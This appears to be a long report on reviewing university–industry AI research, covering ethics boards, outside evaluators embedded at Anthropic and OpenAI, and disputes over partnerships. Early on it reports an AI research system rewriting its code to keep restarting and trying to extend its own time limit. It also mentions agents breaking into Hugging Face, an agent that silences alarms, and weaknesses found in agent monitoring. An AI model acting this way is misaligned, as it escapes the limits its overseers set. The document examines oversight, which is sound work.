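The ethics statement deals with the reviewers and the submitted papers. It does not describe a review of the system's behaviour or of the decision to publish its code under an open licence. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that such systems could overwhelm peer reviewers, use other people's ideas without credit, eliminate scientists' jobs and carry out dangerous experiments. A review that protects participants does not cover most of these harms.

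The AI Scientist runs code it has written. Yamada and colleagues report that this code can interact with the operating system only by exchanging files, within a separate folder for each run, and that each experiment has a time limit. The system also searches the scientific literature online and can write code to load public datasets. An alignment panel would have asked how the team combined these online functions with the restrictions, and would have tried to get around the restrictions.

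When Sakana AI announced an earlier version in August 2024, the company reported that the system had once changed its code so that the program kept restarting itself. In another case, an experiment was taking too long, and the system tried to extend the time limit instead of making the code faster. Alignment reviews are meant to catch agents changing their limits in this way. The company recommended running such systems in isolation.

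UBC's procedure thus worked well for the people and interests it covered, but the board could have approved the same workshop study whether the AI system ran on an isolated machine or one connected to the university-wide network.

### When the company has its own reviewers

Some companies review research internally, including joint work. Microsoft's research arm has had an ethics review programme since 2013, and the company also has its own institutional review board for studies of people. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council assesses research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles, and a separate committee reviews research on human behaviour.

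These bodies can help a university whose committee has no AI specialists. They can also ask about a company's unreleased models without negotiating access. But their members work for a company that may want the result, and outsiders rarely learn what they have refused. Neither company appears to regularly publish figures on the university projects its reviewers have changed or stopped.

When several US institutions work together on research on people that the Common Rule covers, they must use a single review board unless an exception applies. The other institutions agree in writing to rely on that board's decision, though each remains responsible for protecting the participants. A university could therefore rely on another organisation's board. The ethics statement for the UBC project names only the university's board.

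No similar default exists for alignment review. The university can refuse to take part in work that the company has approved internally, but the company can still do that work on its own. In the agent project, the lead professor could even continue the work on the day each week that the company employs him. A joint agreement should therefore name the responsible panel and make its decisions apply to both partners. If each side has a panel and the two disagree, the stricter condition should apply until they settle the disagreement.

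### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, the two companies began giving outsiders much more access to their work than a typical university partner receives. Both had promised this in September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed to "employee-like access" for independent assessors.

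Here outsiders examine the company, the reverse of a university's review of sponsored research. Universities can still learn from the terms, because the two sides argued over the same clauses.

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits |
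| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report | It needs the company's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It cannot freely publish what employees tell it |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training with rewards | The work covers only that run at first |
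| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

#### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

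Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for information in the excluded categories. Outsiders often don't know which document to request, so it helps that an engineer who remembers a strange result can mention it unprompted.

Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic has set up two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval before they publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to require approval while new evaluators learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. This may prevent honest mistakes, but it also means that new evaluators have to satisfy the company before they can speak freely about it.

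#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists resources that the assessors may receive, depending on their task, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. Transluce has six weeks, but it and OpenAI intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

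Evaluators can also use such access to test specific claims about a company's models. Apollo will test four: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Safety cases are made up of smaller claims like these, and Apollo can identify any for which the company's evidence is weak.

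Interviews are more restricted. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a manager's mistake may therefore reasonably decide not to.

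Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI must also approve each member of an assessment team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which could affect its conclusions, but thezvi also thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

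OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its source code and staff, and it had no established model to copy. But Anthropic's agreement with METR a month earlier shows that broader access was possible.

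#### How independent are they?

Evaluators' rights improved quickly during 2026. In June, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's published account of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, and Anthropic disputed that the reported demand described all its discussions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR could publish without its approval.

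Evaluators' independence depends on more than publication rights. Anthropic says they should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a public regulator that the bank cannot replace, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decide whether to invite them back.

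An evaluator with other sources of money can more easily refuse poor terms. According to METR's *Updates*, the organisation raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI's researchers improve the models during training, which thezvi describes as looking a lot like contract work. The results may be valuable, but Goodfire would be a poor choice to judge whether the improved models are safe.

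In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had earlier found several in Anthropic's monitoring. These are METR's own accounts, and they do not establish how serious the vulnerabilities were or whether repairs worked, but they are good evidence that outsiders can find faults that a company's staff have missed.

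Reviewers also need enough time on site. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as far less reliable than a person's. A university panel would have the same problem if it received a year of an agent's command records the week before a release decision.

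#### What universities could ask for

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states near the start that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. Universities could immediately adopt a similar sentence for every sponsored paper. It would add no burden when the sponsor had behaved well, but researchers would have to explain why the sentence was missing if the sponsor had removed something important.

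METR has proposed that AI developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. A university could apply the same terms to its own projects, for example by letting an outside evaluator interview doctoral students privately. The students may know more than the lead professor about what an AI agent did overnight, and privacy would matter because they depend on that professor for their degrees.

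None of the evaluators named in these agreements is a university. Academic researchers might struggle to fit the work around teaching, especially if it requires months in a company's office. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have also discussed barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. A professor who already consults for one AI company could find it hard to evaluate a second, and would not be independent enough to evaluate the first.

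## What happened when universities' AI partnerships were challenged?

A panel could approve every part of the agent project, from the reward to the release of the weights, without considering whether the university should work with that sponsor at all. Partner review covers that question, including who the other organisation is, what else it does and what it gains from the university's help, while project review covers the research. A university may need both, because a harmless project can still help an objectionable partner, and the sponsor of a dangerous project may be one nobody objects to.

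Public disputes about AI partnerships are mostly about the partner, and most start after the university has signed. They give a one-sided picture because a university that turns a partner down early has little reason to announce it.

### KAIST and Hanwha Systems

On 20 February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean research university, opened a centre for AI and national defence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean media reported that the centre would develop autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, began asking KAIST about this in early March and then organised a boycott.

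In their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) promised not to visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to its research until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, also objected to Hanwha because the wider Hanwha group was involved in making cluster munitions, which a UN convention prohibits. South Korea has not signed the convention.

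Shin denied any intention to build such weapons. In Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), he said that the centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, and that KAIST would educate researchers and give advice. He promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. By 9 April the 56 researchers had accepted his assurances and ended the boycott, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

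The boycott produced a clear public promise within days, after a month of private questions had failed to produce one. KAIST denied having a "killer robot" project, and the signatories ended their boycott while the centre and the partnership with Hanwha continued, so the title of Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* is overstated.

The promise also left room for work that could later be used in weapons, and the signatories had asked for assurances but not inspections. The Korea Times (2018) listed the centre's four main tasks as an AI-based command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, aviation training and object tracking. An arms company could build a navigation algorithm into a weapon, and whether a person controls that weapon depends on design decisions that KAIST might never see.

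In his reply, Shin cited KAIST's ethical standards but did not mention any review of the centre before it opened. A project review could have obtained the same promise earlier and attached it to each of the four tasks. Like the promise, it would not have addressed the cluster munitions.

### MIT's list of countries

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has a permanent procedure for reviewing partners. In April 2019 it announced extra checks for proposals involving China, Russia or Saudi Arabia, according to *MIT instates new review process for 'elevated-risk' international proposals* (2019) in the student newspaper, The Tech. MIT also stopped working with the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE, at least temporarily. It said it did so because federal authorities were investigating violations of sanctions, according to Tom's Hardware's *MIT Separates Itself From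 Huawei, ZTE*. MIT therefore based its decision on the companies' legal position, not on any particular research project.

MIT's *Elevated-risk review process* (2024) covers projects with funding, work or collaborators in the three countries, but only if they are under a formal agreement. A faculty committee reviews all of these projects and selected others. A committee of staff and a vice provost checks compliance. A Senior Risk Group, made up of the vice president for research, the general counsel and the vice provost, reviews risk.

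MIT's *Risk Categories for Elevated Risk Reviews* (2024) lists what reviewers consider, including whether anyone could use the results to harm US national security or violate human rights in the partner's country. Reviewers would have to examine the project to judge this, but the partner's country usually determines whether the review takes place. A face-recognition project with a Chinese university would automatically go to the faculty committee, but the same project with an American police supplier would not.

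MIT's *University Engagement with China* (2022) argues that ending the university's Chinese relationships would weaken American science, but that each collaboration now needs clear benefits and well-managed risks. Some MIT staff think the university's security measures go too far. One researcher, Fink, told GBH (2023) that FBI agents had warned him and his colleagues about foreign spies and asked them to vet their staff. He thought law enforcement should come onto campus only when there was clear evidence of a crime.

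Other critics think MIT examines too few partners. *Research for human rights abuses* (2024), an opinion piece in The Tech, argued that MIT was breaking its own rules by accepting research money from Israel's defence ministry, the only foreign military to sponsor research there. Israel is not one of the three listed countries, so its projects get the extra faculty review only if someone selects them.

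A second opinion piece accused Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, of using the ministry's money to develop algorithms that groups of robots could use for surveillance. The Tech retracted the piece in December 2024. In the retraction, *NOTICE* (2024), the editors wrote that the US government funded the grant, under a partnership with the Israeli military. They described the work as basic mathematics for compressing data, unsuitable for the drone applications the students had described. The students maintained that their claims were publicly verifiable, according to The Intercept (2025).

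The editors had corrected the piece under Rus's direction, so the retraction presents her defence well but is not an independent finding. An outside reviewer with the grant documents could have established who paid for what. That might still not have satisfied the students, who objected to the military partner as well as to possible uses of the mathematics.

In September 2025, The Intercept (2025) reported that an MIT professor had withdrawn from an Israeli military grant after hearing from student protesters. The decision did not bind anyone else at the university. A postdoctoral researcher at MIT described it as one of the few known cases in which such pressure had ended a tie with Israel. MIT did not comment.

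### Facebook's money in Munich

In January 2019 Facebook announced a grant of $7.5 million over five years for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, where the embedded ethicists work. Quiñonero Candela (2019), then Facebook's director of applied machine learning, described the institute as independent and the grant as "initial" funding in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*.

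Within weeks, critics were asking whether an institute could study AI ethics freely with money from a company whose AI was so controversial. In the *New Statesman* article *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence of a pioneering new AI ethics institute*, Williams (2019) examined the danger that experts who take such money may lose their freedom to speak. Others called the grant "ethics washing".

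Christoph Lütge, the business ethics professor in charge of the institute, replied in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019) that there were "clear statements" on paper, so the university seems to have considered independence before accepting the money. It could also reasonably argue that big technology companies have money and data that universities lack, and that somebody should use them to study ethics. Early coverage reports no change to the grant in response to the criticism.

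Researchers who hope for a second grant may avoid a subject even when a written guarantee stops the funder from suppressing papers. Reviewing the institute's projects one at a time would not reveal this problem, since each study might be sound. In a partner review, reviewers could ask who chooses the subjects and how much of the budget comes from one company.

### Michigan and Los Alamos

The University of Michigan's recent dispute concerns a government laboratory rather than a company. In December 2024 the university announced a computing and AI research facility with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on US nuclear weapons. The university's *U-M, Los Alamos National Laboratory to jointly develop Michigan-based AI research center* describes two computing centres, one for Los Alamos's national security research and one for academic work. Santa Ono, then the university's president,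 said the partnership would create well-paid jobs and opportunities for students and staff.

In June 2025, the regents, who govern the university, approved the purchase of land in Ypsilanti Township. At an open house on 29 January 2026, a reporter asked Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos, whether the laboratory would use its part of the data center for nuclear weapons research. "The short answer is yes," he replied, according to The Michigan Daily's *Los Alamos confirms UMich data center to be used for nuclear weapons* (2026).

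Residents objected to the effects on the river, woodland and electricity supply, and feared that the site would become a military target. They had little say in the decision because Michigan's public universities are exempt from local zoning laws.

Rohde (2026), a professor at the university, had different objections. In *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, she argued that the partnership would draw researchers and students towards questions useful for nuclear weapons, and that secrecy would make it harder to share knowledge. In August 2026, more than a year and a half after the announcement, she called for a transparent debate across the whole university, which suggests that none had taken place.

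The university has a serious case for the project. In Michigan Public's *University of Michigan chooses site for controversial "computing center" near Ypsilanti* (2026), it said the nuclear work would consist of computer modelling to keep existing weapons safe and reliable without live tests. It said the site would have no weapons manufacturing or hazardous nuclear material. It also promised to limit water use and said the centre would need a tenth of the energy of a typical data centre. Todd Hollon, a neurosurgeon at the university, said in FOX 2's *UM approves $1.25B supercomputing center in Ypsilanti Township* that a lack of computing power was confining his laboratory's AI research to brain tumours, and that more capacity would let it study other cancers.

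The regents approved the project by seven votes to one on 19 November 2026. The first phase will cost $450 million of the total of about $1.25 billion, and the university plans to open the centre by autumn 2031. WEMU's *U-M Board of Regents votes to proceed with Ypsi Township research computing* (2026) reports that Paul Brown, who cast the vote against it, wanted a site in a community that would consent. The approval came with $5 million in commitments to community partnerships.

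The township has not given up. According to WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township vows to continue fight over U-M/Los Alamos computing center* (2026), the township may seek a study of whether the land contains an Indigenous burial ground. It may also challenge the zoning exemption by arguing that 90% of the project is for Los Alamos.

An ordinary university panel could review Hollon's cancer research but not the classified research, which its members would not be allowed to see. For most of the facility, then, the university's main opportunity for ethical review was when it chose its partner.

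### A good project with the wrong partner

The clearest recent example of this problem comes from outside AI. The University of Galway led Asterisk, a €4 million EU project to make hydrogen fuel from seawater. Staff and students objected to one of the project's partners, the Technion, an Israeli university that develops military technology. Galway said in February 2026 that it could not leave without breaking its contract. The Journal's *University of Galway withdraws from major EU-funded project over Israeli involvement* reports that it left anyway on 17 November, although its president, David Burn, still maintained that a lead partner had no legal way to end its role unilaterally.

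The campaigners' argument about the project was that hydrogen can power military drones. But Burn attributed the withdrawal to the university's commitment to human rights and humanitarian law, and he confirmed that Galway would make no new institutional research agreements with Israeli partners. He also said the university would distinguish between the actions of the Israeli government and those of its people. The ban is easy to apply before signing and avoids another struggle over a contract, but it rules out harmless projects as well as dangerous ones.

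A good partner can also sponsor a dangerous project. If a children's hospital sponsored the agent project, few people would object to the hospital, but the agent could be just as capable of breaking into networks.

Universities sometimes answer an objection to a partner by describing how they review projects. In 2026 staff unions at Cardiff and Swansea opposed their universities' membership of a defence alliance run by Britain's Ministry of Defence, fearing it would influence research priorities and compromise the universities' independence. Mansfield's *Staff push back against Welsh universities joining UK defence alliance* reports that Cardiff defended its researchers' freedom to work on national security and said its policies, ethical frameworks and legal obligations governed all research decisions. Those frameworks might stop a harmful study, but Cardiff could not necessarily use them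 to decide whether to join the alliance.

### Did pressure work after signing?

| Dispute | Who made the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST and Hanwha, 2018 | University president | Public promise on autonomous weapons; the partnership continued |
| Facebook and Munich, 2019 | University and company | No reported change to the grant in the first weeks |
| MIT and an Israeli military grant, 2025 | The professor | Withdrawal from one grant |
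| Michigan and Los Alamos, 2024–2026 | Regents | Approval, with $5 million for community partnerships |
| Galway and the Technion, 2026 | University president | Withdrawal, with a ban on new agreements |

Protesters had the most success when one person could grant their demand without giving up much. KAIST gave up little by making its promise, if Shin was telling the truth about the centre. Michigan's regents would have had to abandon or move a project after the university had already spent money on it and planned it for nearly two years.

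Contracts for AI tools show a similar pattern, although they are purchases rather than research partnerships. The University of Colorado delayed students' access to ChatGPT until 14 August after hundreds of faculty members objected, but kept its OpenAI contract, worth about $2 million a year, according to Denver7's *University of Colorado delaying ChatGPT student access after pushback*. California State University renewed its OpenAI contract for three years at $13 million a year despite a faculty petition, according to EdSource's *California State University renews controversial systemwide contract with OpenAI*.

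Objecting before a contract is signed does not guarantee success either. Faculty leaders at the University of California learned of a planned OpenAI contract on 21 October 2026 and asked for a delay on 30 October. The university went ahead in November, at $1.2 million a year. University president James Milliken argues in the Los Angeles Times' *UC jumps into AI with systemwide OpenAI deal as faculty urge caution* (2026) that the contract gives everyone equal access and better data protection, and that nobody has to use the tools. The university had been discussing the deal since the spring, according to KALW's *UC’s agreement with OpenAI prompts faculty concerns over ChatGPT* (2026), so it had time to consult the faculty earlier.

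The University of California requires enhanced approval for certain work with seven countries, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Because this form of partner review uses a list of foreign countries, it would not flag an American AI company, however serious the concerns about its conduct.

In a Daily Bruin opinion column of 12 November 2026, *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that*, Amelia Zai urges researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to weigh the harms of their work with AI companies, even when this conflicts with their ambitions. She mentions the university's $125 million semiconductor centre with Meta and four other companies, but does not identify a harmful project there or propose a review procedure. The column reflects current student opinion and is not evidence that UCLA's partnerships have caused harm.

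Earlier review could probably have secured KAIST's promise without a boycott, and it could have spared Galway a dispute over how to leave. It might not have changed the vote in Michigan, where the regents knew about the objections and still thought the centre worth building. But it would have given people better information while the university could still easily change its plans. Fitch confirmed the nuclear weapons research in reply to a student reporter, 13 months after the university announced the partnership. Reviewers could have asked him the same question in a public review before the announcement.

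## Why do researchers, universities and sponsors avoid or accept review?

Early review may save a university trouble, but the people it burdens are rarely the ones who benefit most. If a panel stops the agent project from releasing a tool for breaking into networks, the decision mainly protects strangers who will never hear of the project, while the doctoral student who waited a month for it publishes later.

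### The doctoral student and the lead researcher

A 30-day review could delay a student's paper long enough for another group to publish the same idea first. It could also make the student miss a conference deadline and wait months for the next one. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) estimates that AI faculty publish more than 4.5 papers per person per year, twice as many as a decade earlier. Laboratories work on several papers at once, so a month's delay to one would not necessarily reduce how many they publish.

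A lead researcher can usually turn to another project during the wait, but has other reasons to avoid trouble. Allen and Taufer (2026) write in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that universities often treat grants as a sign of excellence, and that faculty who need grants for promotion may choose fundable work over the work they consider most important. These faculty also have a reason not to mention a hazard that might put off the funder. The student and the lead researcher may also hope for a job or consulting work from the sponsor. A student who discovers that the agent silences alarms might worry that reporting it will hurt their chances of being hired.

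A researcher who waits weeks for an answer about permission may be less willing to ask next time. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, describes winning access to an AI company's models for a 25-person research team. The university's policy required staff to consult its technology office before acquiring even free AI tools, so Lavinda asked whether the planned use was acceptable. Lavinda received a ticket but still had no substantive answer 18 days later. This is Lavinda's own account of a single case, and it concerns approval of a tool rather than ethics review.

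Review also offers researchers some protection. In Stanford's survey, 73% thought the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely, including everyone who had had to respond to the panel. That belief gives researchers a selfish reason to cooperate. An earth scientist told the interviewers that an expert panel with the power to decide would be "a safeguard" for researchers as well as the public, because researchers are often not qualified to weigh the harms themselves.

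That goodwill probably depends on keeping the workload small. Bernstein and colleagues found that researchers accepted a statement of about a page, but nearly all those interviewed said they would not have time for a more burdensome process. An alignment review that tests containment and inspects training records would require much more work from them.

### The university

A university that delays or refuses a company's offer may have trouble replacing the money. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, and that the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Among 57 American computing departments and schools, research spending grew strongly over the latest year at the best-funded and hardly at all at the poorest. A poorer university therefore has more to fear from losing a sponsor and less money for a review panel.

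Public funders can add to the time pressure. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million competition for AI in science, with a first deadline about six weeks later. A university could spend most of that time assembling partners and a budget, and treat any question about harm as an obstacle.

A university has a stronger reason to accept review than any single researcher does, because a scandal can damage the reputation of the whole institution. When the Linux maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota, the ban also affected people who had nothing to do with the flawed patches. The whole university shared the damage from a paper that stood to benefit two researchers. But a grant counts in this year's budget, while a scandal may never happen or may come years later under a different president.

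A review panel can itself create a reputational risk. Bernstein and colleagues expect that if the ESR misses a hazard, the public will criticise the panel as well as the project. An administrator might therefore conclude that having no panel is safer.

Fear of liability may discourage a university from accepting review, because a review leaves a written record of the dangers it knew about. An injured person's lawyer could use that record if the university went ahead anyway. However, ignorance is a poor defence when the danger was easy to foresee, and a record of sensible precautions could help the university in court. The university also has a good reason to find out how likely an accident is, because it might have to pay for one and the company may not have agreed to share the cost. Lavinda examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing.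 Two AI-assisted readings of the documents gave different counts of the programmes that did not state who was liable for the use: one found five and the other found seven.

### The sponsor

Companies often want results before their competitors have them, and review takes time. It also requires companies to show outsiders unreleased models, internal tests or product plans. Each additional reviewer adds to the risk of a leak, even if all of them sign confidentiality agreements.

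A company may also prefer not to know about a danger. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues recount allegations that four Meta employees made to the US Congress. They said that company lawyers had advised researchers to avoid regulatory concerns by not collecting sensitive data, including data about children using virtual reality devices. The employees also accused Meta of deleting evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the allegation about the lawyers is true, the company saw knowledge of a hazard as a legal risk, and a university panel's list of hazards would pose the same risk.

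Sponsors also want legitimacy, which can make them more willing to accept review. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue that the public sees academic research as more legitimate than a company's own research. A sponsor gains this advantage only if people believe the university could have reached an unwelcome conclusion. The most convenient review for a sponsor would therefore look independent but always approve the project. A university should be suspicious of a company that welcomes a review panel but objects to the panel having the power to refuse.

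Bernstein and colleagues suggest other commercial motives for review, which can help a company protect its reputation, keep public trust and prepare for future regulation. An accident can make these motives much stronger, as the attack on Hugging Face seems to have done for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How common are ties to companies?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) was an early attempt to count these ties. It examined 267 computer science faculty members at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, using their websites and published CVs. It counted 14 companies as "Big Tech", including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Direct funding meant a grant or award to the faculty member. A broader measure also included company money during graduate study and any past work for a company, including internships.

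| | All computer science faculty (267) | Faculty with a paper on AI ethics or fairness (49) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct funding, among those whose funding is known | 77 of 149 (52%) | 19 of 33 (58%) |
| Direct funding, if every unknown case had none | 29% | 39% |
| Any financial tie, among those whose history is known | 125 of 148 (84%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |
| Any financial tie, if every unknown case had none | 47% | 65% |

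The 97% figure covers only 33 people and includes internships from long before they became professors. Direct funding was no more common among the ethics researchers than among AI faculty in general, 58% of whom had received it, counting only those whose funding status was known. Companies may therefore have been funding AI as a whole, with no special interest in its critics. The four universities are among the richest in the field, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from them.

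Counting papers instead of people gives much lower figures. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, because researchers sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder and may not mention free computing or model access. The data also end before ChatGPT brought much more money into the field.

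*Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) has more recent data on AI in science generally, drawn from 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite AI models. Of these, 2.6% acknowledged private funding alone, and another 12.2% acknowledged both private and public funding. "Private" here includes charitable foundations, and 48.3% of the papers had no identifiable funder.

A professor can easily have ties to a company even if most of their papers mention no company funding. For a conflict-of-interest check, the person's ties matter more than a paper's funding, because someone who once worked for a sponsor, or hopes to, may be biased even on a project the sponsor does not fund.

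### Computing power and departures

Companies can also influence universities through resources that academics cannot afford. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. In a 2024 survey cited by Allen and Taufer, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from universities.

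Institutions with more computing power seem to have more influence, though the link is uncertain. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found only a modest correlation between an institution's number of graphics processors and citations to its papers, and a stronger one for total computing power. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which uses papers from leading language processing conferences, disputes any simple connection. Well-equipped laboratories may also attract researchers whose work would have been widely cited anyway.

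Many researchers leave universities for companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites earlier work by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that 70% of new doctoral graduates go straight into industry. Gnewuch and colleagues cite another study, in which 25% of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to companies. These second-hand figures describe different groups, so they do not show a trend. They suggest that a doctoral student's next employer may well be a company, which gives the student a reason not to annoy one, though they do not show that students have avoided review for this reason.

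Departures can weaken review more directly. A panel for the agent project needs someone who has trained agents, and the best candidate may already have left for the sponsor. If the university then invites that person back as an outside expert, the panel gets the knowledge it needs, but from someone with a conflict of interest as the sponsor's employee.

### Does company money change the research?

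Company-funded papers attract more attention. Among the conference papers from 2018 to 2022, company-funded work had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for work with other funders and 10 for work with none. But companies may choose researchers who are already successful, and they often pay for software and models that later researchers have to cite. Gnewuch and colleagues also describe company-funded research as increasingly insular because its papers cite one another more than average, but they found an even stronger tendency towards in-group citation among papers with other funding and among papers with none.

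Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that privately funded papers were more likely to modify or build on an AI model than papers with no identified funder. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits from companies were less likely to use open-weight models. The credits may lead researchers to the sponsor's closed models, or researchers who already prefer closed models may be more likely to apply for credits. The study presents its results as associations and cannot separate these explanations. Whether a model is open or closed matters to a reviewer because nobody outside the company can inspect a closed model's weights or guarantee that the model will remain unchanged.

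The most detailed evidence on choice of topic comes from social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for recent funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, employment there, or joint work with their staff. They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but a reader could have identified them from the article itself in only 20%. Among 227 articles with no declared competing interests, 42% had ties that fell within the journals' time limits for disclosure.

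Articles with company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. This would suit a company that prefers to blame its users rather than its product. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove funding caused the pattern. Another possible explanation is that researchers who want to run experiments on users need a company's help more than other researchers do.

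A company could produce such a pattern without asking anyone to change a result. Suppose one honest researcher studies how users can learn to recognise false headlines, and another studies whether a platform's ranking system spreads them. If the platform funds only the first, that researcher can hire more students, publish more papers and be promoted sooner. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues call this "industrial selection".

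Company funding might favour one kind of AI safety review over another. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes corporate research as concentrating on alignment and testing before release, and giving less attention to problems such as bias after release. A university that relied on company money could end up with good tools for examining an AI agent's behaviour but few people studying its effects on workers.

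None of these figures shows that company money makes a laboratory less likely to seek review. The nearest evidence is Hawkins and Mittelstadt's unadjusted comparison of mixed and purely academic teams. A stronger study would follow researchers who narrowly won a company grant and those who narrowly missed it. If the two groups had similar records before the decision but afterwards chose different topics or sought review at different rates, the money would be a likely cause.

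Universities need not wait for that proof before checking for conflicts of interest, including those of the reviewers. In the social media study, editors with recent company ties handled 35% of the articles that had an academic editor, and none of the articles disclosed those ties. Public funding records showed only 14% of the years in which the editors' own CVs listed company money. A university choosing a panel should therefore ask for full CVs.

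### The case for company money

Abdalla and Abdalla want universities to end or severely limit their financial ties with technology companies, as some health researchers have proposed for other industries. This would remove many conflicts of interest, but also much of what academics need to study the companies' products. They acknowledge that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to systems they protect as trade secrets, and they hope that legislation will one day force companies to provide it.

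Until then, cooperation has practical benefits. Anthropic, for example, has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. A sponsor can also supply realistic problems. The agent team trains on invented faults in fictitious networks, and a company's records of real faults would help it find out whether the agent is safe outside the laboratory. The team would then need a plan for protecting any personal data in those records.

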